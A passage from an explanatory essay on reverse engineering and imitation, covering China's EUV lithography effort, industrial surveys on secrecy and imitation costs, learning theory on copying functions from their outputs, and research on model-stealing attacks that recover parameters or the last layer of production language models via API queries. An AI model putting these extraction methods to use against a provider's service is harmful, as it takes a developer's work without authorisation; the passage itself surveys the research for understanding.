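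Former ASML engineers supplied knowledge that the project could not get from the parts. The project recruited recently retired staff, gave them false names and paid them large signing bonuses. The sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. If so, much of China's progress came from people rather than from the machines themselves.

The builders used some of the second-hand parts in the prototype, including restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Like the tyres that Soviet agents bought for the Tu-4, these parts let them avoid a manufacturing problem without solving it. The optics have been the greatest difficulty. EUV machines focus light with mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make, and the project has struggled to obtain similar ones. A Chinese institute developed optics that worked well enough for testing but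 needed significant refinement. The prototype is also many times larger than ASML's machine, which is the size of a school bus.

ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 would be only five years after the prototype, but a few working chips are much easier to make than commercial quantities. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, said the Chinese "aren't starting from zero" because commercial EUV already exists.

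### Chinese lithography in late 2026

The prototype had still not produced a working chip by October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. That autumn a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited but did not switch on an EUV light source that it said could produce more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. The real gap is probably wider because, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company seems to have measured the light at its source, whereas ASML measures it after mirrors have collected it.

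Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One suggested that the announcements of progress were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies to lift export restrictions.

Some Chinese developers are also moving away from ASML's design. EUVIC Optics, which raised about $7 million in November 2026, plans to replace the usual carbon dioxide lasers with solid-state ones and use mirrors assembled from many small elements, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). The company says its prototype light source can already help inspect chips for defects. A company that chooses different components can learn less from ASML's parts, but it may not need some of the parts that Chinese suppliers can't make.

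China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which ASML has sold there for years. It began producing its own advanced DUV machines in 2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the country's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If that is right, Chinese engineers still needed the original supplier's lenses even though they had complete DUV machines to study.

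## Surveys of how quickly firms' secrets spread

A finished chip reveals little about how the factory made it. Economists have surveyed industrial managers to find out whether manufacturing processes generally stay secret longer than products. The surveys cover ordinary innovations in industries such as pumps and plastics, so they are less biased toward famous cases than histories of copied bombers are.

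### What it costs to imitate a product

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would involve. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long.

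Individual products varied widely around the averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had long experience making related products and had learned things its patents did not reveal.

The 65 percent figure probably understates how much imitators saved on research, because it includes the cost of factories and marketing. Suppose an innovator spends $50 million on research and $50 million on its plant and product launch. An imitator that spends the same on plant and launch but only $65 million in total spends $15 million on research, 70 percent less than the innovator.

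The 70 percent figure also doesn't measure how far the imitator is behind, because it covers only the time from the start of the imitator's own research. If the innovator needed five years, the imitator needs three and a half, and it will be that far behind if it starts when the product goes on sale. If it hears about the project a year before then and starts immediately, it may be only two and a half years behind, although it will have no product to examine in the first year.

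A survey of 100 American firms that Mansfield published in 1985 found that rivals generally learned of development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. But a rival that knows how a product works may still need years to make one. The survey's averages do not separate what rivals learned from the product itself from what they learned through other sources, such as departing staff.

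### Secrecy for products and for processes

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. The managers rated ways of protecting an innovation, and ways of learning about a competitor's, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They also estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to affect the market.

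In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh put similar questions to 1,478 industrial research laboratories, and they published the results in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked what percentage of a firm's recent innovations each method had effectively protected, which is more concrete than a rating from 1 to 7.

In the table, lead time means a firm's head start over its imitators.

| Survey | Measure | Products | Processes |
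|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues, 1983 | Secrecy as protection (1–7) | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| | Patents as protection against copying (1–7) | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| | Lead time as protection (1–7) | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| | Reverse engineering as a way to learn (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| | Industries where duplicating a typical unpatented innovation takes a year or less | 66% | 57% |
| | The same for a major unpatented innovation | 19% | 17% |
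| Cohen and colleagues, 1994 | Innovations that secrecy effectively protected | Just over 50% | About the same |

In the 1983 survey, managers rated secrecy as more effective for processes than for products, and reverse engineering as more effective for products. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest. The 0.74-point gap in the secrecy ratings is less than half the typical spread among individual managers' answers.

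The economist Zvi Griliches, commenting on this survey, doubted that one manager's rating of 5 meant the same as another's. This is a bigger problem for comparing industries than for comparing products with processes, because the same managers rated both products and processes, and a manager who tends to give high ratings would probably do so for both. Griliches found that ratings of secrecy differed so little between industries that chance could explain the differences.

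In 1983 secrecy ranked behind lead time for both products and processes. By 1994 it was the most effective method for processes and tied with lead time as the most effective for products. Of the 33 industries that could be compared across the two surveys, none had secrecy among its two best methods for products in 1983, but 24 did in 1994.

Cohen and colleagues do not know what caused the change. They doubt the questions' new wording explains it, because a 1995 pilot survey by the National Science Foundation used ratings like those of 1983 and still placed secrecy just behind lead time for products. That survey covered only 236 firms and a limited range of industries. Firms had also become more worried about how much a patent application discloses. One chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

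Japanese managers who answered the same questions around that time rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods. How well secrecy works, at least in managers' opinion, therefore seems to depend on the country, the period, and whether a firm is protecting a product or a process.

Findings on the value of a head start were more consistent, since lead time scored well for products in all three American surveys. Economists still rely on this finding. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) assumes that innovators depend on lead time to recover their investment when patents and similar rights are ineffective. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show whether managers would give the same answers today.

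### How process secrets get out

A steel mill can sell its bars to anyone and still keep outsiders away from its furnace, so a competitor can cut up and test a bar but cannot watch the mill make it. A new product is harder to hide than a process because the firm wants to advertise it and get it to customers, who can then examine it. If examining products were the only way to learn a competitor's secrets, processes should be much safer than products.

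But managers in the 1983 survey also rated several other ways of learning about a competitor's technology, and most worked about equally well for products and processes. Hiring the competitor's researchers scored 4.08 for products and 4.02 for processes. Publications and technical meetings scored 4.07, and conversations with the competitor's employees 3.64, for both products and processes. Restricting access to a factory does little to prevent any of these.

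Engineers may even give process secrets to competitors deliberately. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) reports interviews with 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of them traded process know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call a counterpart at another mill, who would help if the information was not vital and the caller seemed likely to return the favour. Some mills trained competitors' workers for free.

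Equipment suppliers also visited the mills and quickly spread news of any modifications they noticed. Customers asked for tours to check quality and could notice changes too. One mill still kept a rolling technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, when a typical minimill product cost about $284 a ton to make. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

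Von Hippel chose the eleventh mill, Quanex, because others in the industry had described it as an exception. It allowed no plant visits and believed that this protected its know-how. His less systematic evidence from other industries suggests that aerospace firms commonly traded know-how, while makers of powdered metal parts rarely or never did. Processes can therefore stay secret, but only if a firm restricts what its staff, suppliers and visitors pass on.

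The gap may also be small because firms keep products secret too, until they go on sale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a firm may rely on secrecy during development and switch to patents and marketing afterwards. A manager could then truthfully say that secrecy had protected a product that any competitor can now buy. A rival that wants to duplicate a product must also work out how to manufacture it, so the duplication times for products already include the time needed to recover or replace some process knowledge.

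### Who profits when others can copy

A firm whose product is easy to imitate may still earn most of the profit from it. Teece argued in his 1986 paper that who profits from an innovation depends on how easily others can imitate it and on who owns the other assets needed to exploit it, such as factories, distribution and customer service. For example, if a small company invents a hospital scanner that competitors can easily copy, a large manufacturer that already has a factory and service engineers near every major hospital may earn more from the scanner than the inventor does. If the large manufacturer had invented it, a small imitator might have struggled to sell any.

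The surveys support this argument. In 1983, managers rated sales and service the most effective way to protect a new product, at 5.59 out of 7, ahead of lead time and well ahead of secrecy. In the 1994 survey, industries that relied on lead time also tended to rely on their manufacturing and sales capabilities. Cohen and colleagues regard this as confirmation of Teece's view.

In the median industry in 1983, managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. They also rated a firm's own research above reverse engineering as a way to learn about a competitor's technology, even for products. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, in which firms need to do their own research to understand what others have done.

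### Whether modern weapons are harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Imperial Germany built a battleship to rival Britain's Dreadnought and challenged British superiority, but China has struggled to build jet fighters that match America's.

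Small faults explain much of the difficulty of copying. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. Complexity makes such faults harder to avoid. If a copier has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each critical part right, a machine with 100 such parts has about a 90 percent chance of having no faults. With 1,000 parts, the chance falls to about 37 percent. Testing can find many of the faults, but it takes time and money.

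The last improvements can be especially expensive. Engineers on the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the final 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the project's cost, Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post. They added that knowing exactly how to produce a particular material might be decisive at that stage. A captured aircraft is unlikely to supply all of this process knowledge.

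The 1983 survey offers some independent support. Guided missiles were among the products that managers considered very costly to duplicate despite weak patent protection. Levin and colleagues attributed the high cost to the products' complexity.

*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the same journal. The contrast between Germany and China does not isolate the effect of complexity, which weakens the argument. Germany was already a leading industrial power when it built its battleships, while Chinese industry was far behind America's when it began working on modern fighters. China's lower absorptive capacity could therefore explain part of the difference.

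The example of engines has also become weaker. Gilli and Gilli emphasised China's failure to make reliable, powerful engines for its fighters, but Chinese factories have since put their own engines into new J-10s and J-20s. The long delay supports the claim that complex weapons are slow to copy. It does not show that imitation saved no time, because no one knows how long Chinese engineers would have needed without examining any Russian or Western engines.

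### AI answers as products and as training material

The distinction between product and process also applies to AI, but it protects the developer less. A developer can keep its training method inside the company, as a steel mill keeps its furnace, and give customers only the model's answers. The surveys suggest that the method would be more exposed to departing staff and engineers who talk to outsiders than to customers.

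But a rival that trains its own model on those answers may not need the leader's method, only some way of training. A car buyer, by contrast, cannot feed the car into a factory to make more cars. A developer can therefore keep its process entirely secret and still help a competitor by selling the product. If the developer uses the model only in-house, the model itself becomes part of a hidden process.

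The American surveys covered manufacturing firms between the early 1980s and 1995. Managers who estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate a pump had no reason to consider a product that could help train its own replacement, so their estimates are a poor guide to the lag between AI models. Teece's argument applies more directly, because a rival that trains a good model on a leading model's answers still needs computing power to serve customers and a way to reach them. A large technology company is more likely than a startup to have both.

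## What theory says about learning a function from its answers

Before training on a leading model's answers, a rival would want to know how many it must collect and whether any number would be enough. Computer scientists study this kind of problem in learning theory. They treat a deployed system as a function, a rule that gives an output for each input, and work out how many outputs a learner must see to build a copy. A handful is enough for some functions, but others require more outputs than anyone could collect or make sense of.

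### Random examples and chosen questions

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defined what it means to learn a function from random examples. The learner sees cases as often as they come up in ordinary use. With high probability, it must produce a program that computes the function correctly on all but a small fraction of the cases that come up. The learner's running time may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*³, but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

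Suppose a bank lends to anyone who meets every condition on a secret list, and each condition allows at most two alternatives, such as "has a job or a guarantor". A competitor that sees only successful applications can list every possible condition of this form and cross out any that a successful applicant fails to meet. The remaining conditions always include all of the bank's, so if the competitor lends only to people who meet all of them, it never approves someone the bank would reject. It may turn away some applicants the bank would accept, because it may not yet have crossed out every condition that isn't the bank's.

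Valiant's analysis implies that the competitor needs no more than about

2*h*(*S* + ln *h*)

examples, where *S* is the number of conditions it might have to cross out, and 1/*h* is both the error and the risk of failure it accepts. If the application form records 50 yes-or-no facts, *S* is at most 101², or 10,201. With *h* at 100, two million applications give the competitor a 99 percent chance of wrongly rejecting no more than 1 percent of the applicants the bank would accept. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to fill in the form, so the competitor has seen almost none of them.

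In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared several kinds of question that a learner might choose to ask. One of her examples is a learner working out which of two poker hands wins. In a membership query, the learner picks two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The reply is either "yes" or a pair of hands for which the rule is wrong.

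A customer of an AI service can make something like a membership query through the API. No provider would answer an equivalence query, but Angluin showed that random testing can replace it if an approximate copy is good enough. A copy that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 500 random tests.

A learner that can use both kinds of query can copy some systems exactly, matching the original on every input. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, proved this for regular languages. These are the sets of inputs that a machine with a fixed number of internal states, like a simple vending machine, can recognise.

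### A price formula, a password and a secret key

A courier charges a fixed fee plus an amount per kilogram and an amount per kilometre. A competitor asks for three quotes and gets €4 for zero weight and zero distance, €6 for one kilogram and zero distance, and €4.50 for zero weight and one kilometre. The competitor now knows that the fixed fee is €4 and the rates are €2 per kilogram and €0.50 per kilometre, so it can work out the price of any parcel.

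The same method works for any linear function of *d* inputs:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = b + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d

Setting every input to zero gives *b*. Setting each input to one in turn, with the others at zero, gives the remaining *d* numbers, so *d* + 1 queries are enough for an exact copy. The choice of queries matters, because three quotes for the same distance would not separate the charge per kilometre from the fixed fee. The competitor must also be right that the formula is linear, because *d* + 1 quotes would not reveal a surcharge on parcels over 30 kilograms.

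The other extreme is a program that outputs 1 for a single secret password of *n* bits and 0 for everything else. Angluin shows that copying it exactly takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, because each wrong guess eliminates only one password. A 40-bit password would take up to about a trillion guesses, or 13 days at a million guesses a second. A 128-bit password would take up to about 10¹⁹ years, even at a trillion guesses a second.

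An approximate copy of the same program is easy to make, because a program that always outputs 0 is wrong only on the password. If the password's owner logs in often, the learner will probably find the password among its random examples and can then make an exact copy. Angluin calculates that the number of random examples needed for an approximate copy grows only in proportion to *n*.

Some functions also resist approximate copying. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) shows how to build a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient learner can distinguish from random ones without the secret key. The construction starts with a generator that stretches a short random string into one twice as long. No efficient test can tell the longer string from a truly random one. The owner splits each output into a left half and a right half.

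To compute the function for the input 011, the owner feeds the key into the generator and keeps the left half of the output, because the first bit is 0. The next two bits are 1, so the owner twice feeds the kept half back in and keeps the right half of the output. The last half kept is the answer. An *n*-bit input takes only *n* steps, but there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of steps.

The proof replaces the strings along these paths with truly random ones, one level at a time. A learner that could detect the change at some level could also tell the generator's output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption about the generator. So if such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe but no one has proved, an efficient learner cannot predict the function's next answer, even if it chose all the earlier queries. Valiant had similarly argued that no efficient learner can copy a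 cipher from its answers if the cipher stays secure against an opponent who can see the encryption of any message they choose.

The learner usually has enough information to determine the key. If the key and each answer are 128 bits long, two or three answers will almost certainly fit only one key. But no known method finds that key much faster than trying every possible key, which would take far too long.

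The chip in a payment card similarly uses a secret key to compute a code from the details of each transaction, and sends that code to the shop's terminal. A thief who records thousands of these codes still cannot compute the next one. A deployed artifact can therefore answer queries for years without leaking its capability. The argument for an inevitable leak relies on the claim that exposed outputs let rivals reproduce a capability, but this is not true of every function.

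### Publishing a program without revealing how it works

The owner of a payment card holds the chip but cannot easily read the key inside. Developers use obfuscation to attempt the same protection with software alone, rewriting a program so that no one who runs it can understand how it works. An ideal obfuscated program would reveal only what a person could learn by sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

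In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing more than its answers do. Their proof uses two programs that contain the same pair of secret strings, *a* and *b*. Program C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program's code as input and runs it on *a*. D outputs the secrets if the result is *b*, and zero otherwise.

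To learn the secrets, someone who can only send queries would have to guess *a*, or write a program that turns *a* into *b* without knowing either. In practice they get only zeros. Someone who has C's code can give it to D, which then outputs the secrets. This works however thoroughly the developer has scrambled the code, because the scrambled version still turns *a* into *b*. Combining C and D gives a single program that no one can obfuscate in the ideal sense.

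Such a program is contrived, and the theorem does not rule out obfuscating more ordinary ones. For example, a website that stores only a scrambled form of each password has something close to an obfuscated password checker. Someone who steals the scrambled passwords still has to guess the originals, which is practically impossible if they are long and random.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, such as one that computes (*x* + 1)² and one that computes *x*² + 2*x* + 1, no efficient test should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to do this for all programs, assuming that four mathematical problems cryptographers had already studied are as hard as they seem.

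Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that the obfuscated program hides a secret if an equally long program could compute the same function without revealing it. It offers no protection when every program that computes the function reveals the secret, as in the example by Barak and colleagues. Known methods for it are also far too slow for a program the size of a language model.

Even ideal obfuscation cannot protect a function that can be learned from its answers. The courier's competitor learned the prices from three quotes without looking at the code, and an obfuscated program would have given the same quotes.

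A developer that keeps its model behind an API already hides the weights as well as ideal obfuscation would. It can also limit how many queries it answers for each customer, whereas a rival with an obfuscated copy on its own computers could query it as often as it liked.

### Learning a language model

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a copy has to match the probabilities of whole texts. A rival that can only read the model's texts learns from random examples, which can make even very simple models hard to copy.

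Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then one more. The last bit is 1 if a secret subset of the first 100 contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but the model flips it a tenth of the time. No one knows an efficient way to find the subset from such texts. But a rival that can choose the first 100 bits can find it easily. The rival sets one bit to 1 and the rest to 0, requests the last bit 21 times and takes the majority result. That result is almost certainly 1 if the chosen position is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Repeating this for every position takes 2,100 queries.

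Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* that chosen queries help in the same way with hidden Markov models, simple models in which each token depends on a hidden state that changes at random from step to step. If the learner can choose the beginning of a text and see exact probabilities for what follows, it can copy any such model efficiently. If it sees only sampled continuations, their method requires the model to meet a further condition.

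In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) removed that condition and extended the result to a larger class of models. A language model can be described by a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, a column for every continuation, and the probability of that continuation in each cell. The table is far too large to write down, but if it has rank *d*, every row is a weighted sum of the same *d* rows, so the learner needs only those rows and a way to find the weights. The table for a hidden Markov model with *d* hidden states has rank at most *d*.

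Real language models do not fit this description. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that different beginnings lead to almost entirely different long continuations. The row for a text that begins as a recipe has nearly all its probability in columns where the row for one that begins as a legal contract has almost none, so neither row helps predict the other.

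The same researchers had found a more realistic version of the idea in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025). They filled the table with logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. In five small open models with roughly one to seven billion parameters, tables covering up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations were approximately low-rank. An untrained version of one model did not show this pattern, so the structure seems to come from training. The researchers also generated a plausible continuation of one prompt by combining a model's outputs for unrelated and even nonsensical prompts.

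A learner who can request logits can provably learn a model whose logit table has exactly rank *d* with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models* extends this result to models that are only approximately low-rank. The learner keeps a set of sample beginnings and a set of test continuations. It predicts the logits for a new beginning as a weighted sum of the logits for its sample beginnings, using weights that fit the test continuations. It then compares its predictions with the real model's logits on fresh text.

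If a prediction fails, the learner takes the continuation that exposed the failure, adds it to its tests, and starts again. Each failure adds a new direction in a space of *d* dimensions, so this can happen only about *d* times at each position in the text. Errors could multiply from token to token, so at each step the learner recomputes the weights for the whole text and limits their size.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proven number of queries is

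T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and ε is the error the learner accepts. With texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, this comes to about 6 × 10⁵⁶ queries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The formula is an upper limit for one algorithm, and a better algorithm might need far fewer.

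Real models are also far from satisfying the theorem's assumption. The error of the rank-*d* approximation has to be smaller than about *d*^−9.5, but in the model that Golowich and colleagues measured, it shrank only as *d*^−0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as high.

A simplified version of the algorithm produced readable stories when researchers tested it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes for children, though in one story an upset baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". This is good evidence that the method captures some real structure, but it is far from copying a commercial model.

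These results assume that the service returns logits, but some commercial services return only sampled tokens. A rival can estimate logits from samples, but measuring the logit of a token that appears once in a billion tries takes billions of repeats of the same prompt. Some services let customers raise the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common and greatly reduces the number of samples needed. It is an open question whether a learner can work efficiently from ordinary samples. Golowich and colleagues note that an efficient method, if precise enough, would also solve what appears to be an open problem about learning logical functions.

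A rival may be able to learn part of a model exactly with much less effort. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that the last step in a typical language model multiplies a fairly short list of numbers by a large matrix to get tens of thousands of logits. Because the list is short, the matrix has low rank, and a rival can recover it from the logits, as researchers have done with commercial services. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) shows that even the order in which a model ranks tokens, without the logits, can reveal the matrix's approximate shape. The proof makes strong assumptions about the model's internal numbers and sets no upper limit on how many rankings the rival needs.

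Even exact logits don't fully determine the weights. If the developer doubled every number in the last matrix and halved every number in the list it multiplies, the logits would stay the same. No query could reveal the change, but a rival that only wants a working copy doesn't need to know about it.

### Illustration: how much information 45 million answers hold

There are only 2ᵏ possible sets of replies to *k* yes-or-no questions, so a rival cannot use them to single out one candidate from more than 2ᵏ, however good its methods.

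Suppose a rival collects 45 million answers, roughly the scale of the campaigns that AI developers have reported, and each answer is 2,000 tokens long. If the model has a vocabulary of at most 131,072 tokens, which is 2¹⁷, each token carries no more than 17 bits of information. Suppose also that the model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each in 8 bits. Then:

- the answers carry at most 45 million × 2,000 × 17 ≈ 1.5 trillion bits
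- the weights hold 1 trillion × 8 = 8 trillion bits

The answers carry less than a fifth of the information needed to specify an arbitrary set of weights, so the rival cannot use them to make a bit-for-bit copy. The shortfall is probably much larger, because most tokens are partly predictable from the ones before and carry far fewer than 17 bits.

If the service returned logits as well as text, each token would come with up to 131,072 numbers, and the rival would receive far more than 8 trillion bits. The rival would still have to find a way to compute the weights from this data.

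The rival also needs much less than a bit-for-bit copy. The courier's pricing software might fill a gigabyte, yet three quotes were enough to reproduce its prices. Many different sets of weights can make a model equally capable, and any of them would do. The rival can also start with a fluent, knowledgeable model, so the answers have to supply only what that model lacks, which the count does not measure.

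### Worst cases and useful models

If pseudorandom functions exist, an engineer could set the weights of a neural network so that it computes one, so no efficient method can copy every neural network from its answers. But the developer of a language model finds the weights by training on examples, and such training would fail on a pseudorandom function. Much of what the model can do must therefore be learnable from examples of some kind, given enough data and computing power.

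The model's answers may not be the right examples to learn from, though. The developer may have trained it on private records, or on millions of computer-scored attempts at a task. Some facts stored in the model may also be as hard to find as a password. If the model learned an obscure compound's melting point from a single document, a rival is unlikely to get the figure without asking about that compound.

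Theorems that guarantee successful copying are also a poor guide to what a rival can do in practice. In these theorems, the learner starts with no model of its own and must match the probabilities of entire texts. A rival that already has a good model can succeed without matching them, because its customers won't mind if it words a correct answer differently. Training might therefore work well with millions of queries even though no theorem guarantees it.

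However, an approximate copy can meet Valiant's definition of success and still be worth little. A copy that answered 99 percent of queries correctly would satisfy the definition with *h* set at 100. If the remaining 1 percent were the difficult engineering problems that customers paid the leading developer most to solve, the rival would have nothing to offer those customers.

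## Experiments that recover a model's parameters through queries

If a rival computed a model's weights exactly, its copy would give the same answers as the original, even on the 1 percent of queries that an approximate copy gets wrong. Researchers have done this kind of parameter extraction on simple statistical models and small neural networks, but they have recovered only the last layer of commercial large language models.

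### Simple models on commercial services

By 2016, companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML let customers upload data and train a model on it, and some let the model's owner charge others for predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that someone buying predictions could often reconstruct the model from them. They attacked models on real services, but they had trained those models themselves, in their own accounts.

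One common type of model, logistic regression, estimates a probability *p*, such as the chance that a borrower will default, from *d* facts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d))

Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns this into a linear formula like the courier's. The services reported *p* very precisely, so *d* + 1 queries were enough to solve for every number in the model. Tramèr and colleagues copied an Amazon model for recognising digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Copying a decision tree on BigML required a different method and took up to 4,013 queries and 35 minutes.

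Reporting only the predicted class, without the probability, slowed extraction but did not prevent it. For some types of model, the attack needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 percent of inputs.

### Exact copies of small neural networks

In the networks that researchers have extracted most successfully, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes on the total only if it is positive. A neuron that computes 2*x* + 3*y* − 6, for example, switches on at the line 2*x* + 3*y* = 6. When an attacker's queries cross that line, the slope of the network's output changes, and the changes in the *x* and *y* directions are in the ratio 2 to 3. From this ratio, the attacker learns the neuron's weights except for their scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make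 up for it, but the attacker must still determine which side of the line activates the neuron. After recovering every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can calculate what the second layer receives and repeat the process.

In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues extracted a network with 100,000 parameters this way, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. In 2024 another team reported extracting 1.2 million parameters, but it assumed it already knew the size of every weight and found only the signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reported later tests in which the method for finding the sizes generally failed after the third layer.

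Liu and colleagues fixed several causes of this failure and carried out the first complete extraction of networks with eight layers, each with eight neurons. The copies' outputs were within 0.04 percent of the originals' on 73 percent of inputs. These networks were deeper than the one from 2020 but smaller, with about 7,000 and 25,000 parameters. The attacker had to know the network's architecture, be able to submit any numbers as inputs, and see the raw outputs, computed with 64-bit precision.

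The newest attacks work when the attacker sees only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". The boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker looks for bends in the boundary. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted trained networks with 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers, or about 14,000 parameters. The copies gave the same label as the original on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network. Recovering these roughly 2,600 parameters took about 2.1 billion queries, compared with about 160 million for an earlier attack that saw the raw outputs.

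Extraction from labels also gets harder with depth. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding inputs at which it switches gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper. The paper's solution is to infer the neuron's weights from later layers.

Close agreement between a copy's predictions and the original's does not prove that the attacker found the right weights. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) used inside information about the target network, including its true weights in the step that determines signs. Without those weights, that step got more signs wrong, but the finished copy's predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

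These methods do not work on language models. An attacker has to change an input very slightly to find where a slope changes, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. The methods also cannot handle some of its components, such as attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that a learner can copy a transformer, the usual design for language models, if the transformer has only one layer and returns exact numbers. Commercial models have many layers, and one with a trillion weights would be ten million times the size of the network extracted in 2020.

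### The rank of a language model's outputs

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the other end of the model, with the last layer. This layer turns a short list of numbers, called the hidden vector, into logits. The vector's length, *h*, is the hidden dimension. Because *h* is usually only a few thousand, far less than the size of the vocabulary, an attacker can recover *h* and, up to an ambiguity, the layer's matrix from the logits.

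Take a toy model with a hidden dimension of 3 and a vocabulary of five words. Its matrix has one row per word:

- cat: (1, 0, 0)
- dog: (0, 1, 0)
- sun: (0, 0, 1)
- rain: (1, 1, 0)
- snow: (0, 1, 2)

To get the logit for "snow", the model multiplies the first number in the hidden vector by 0, the second by 1 and the third by 2, and adds the results. An attacker sends four prompts and sees the logits but not the hidden vectors.

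| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | sun | rain | snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | (5, 1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The attacker cannot make the logits for any one of A, B and C by combining the other two sets. But the logits for D are twice those for A, minus those for B, plus those for C. The logits for every further prompt will also be a combination of those for A, B and C, because any three-number hidden vector is a combination of their hidden vectors. The outputs therefore have rank 3, which is the hidden dimension. If the hidden dimension had been 5, the logits for D would almost certainly not have been a combination of the other three sets.

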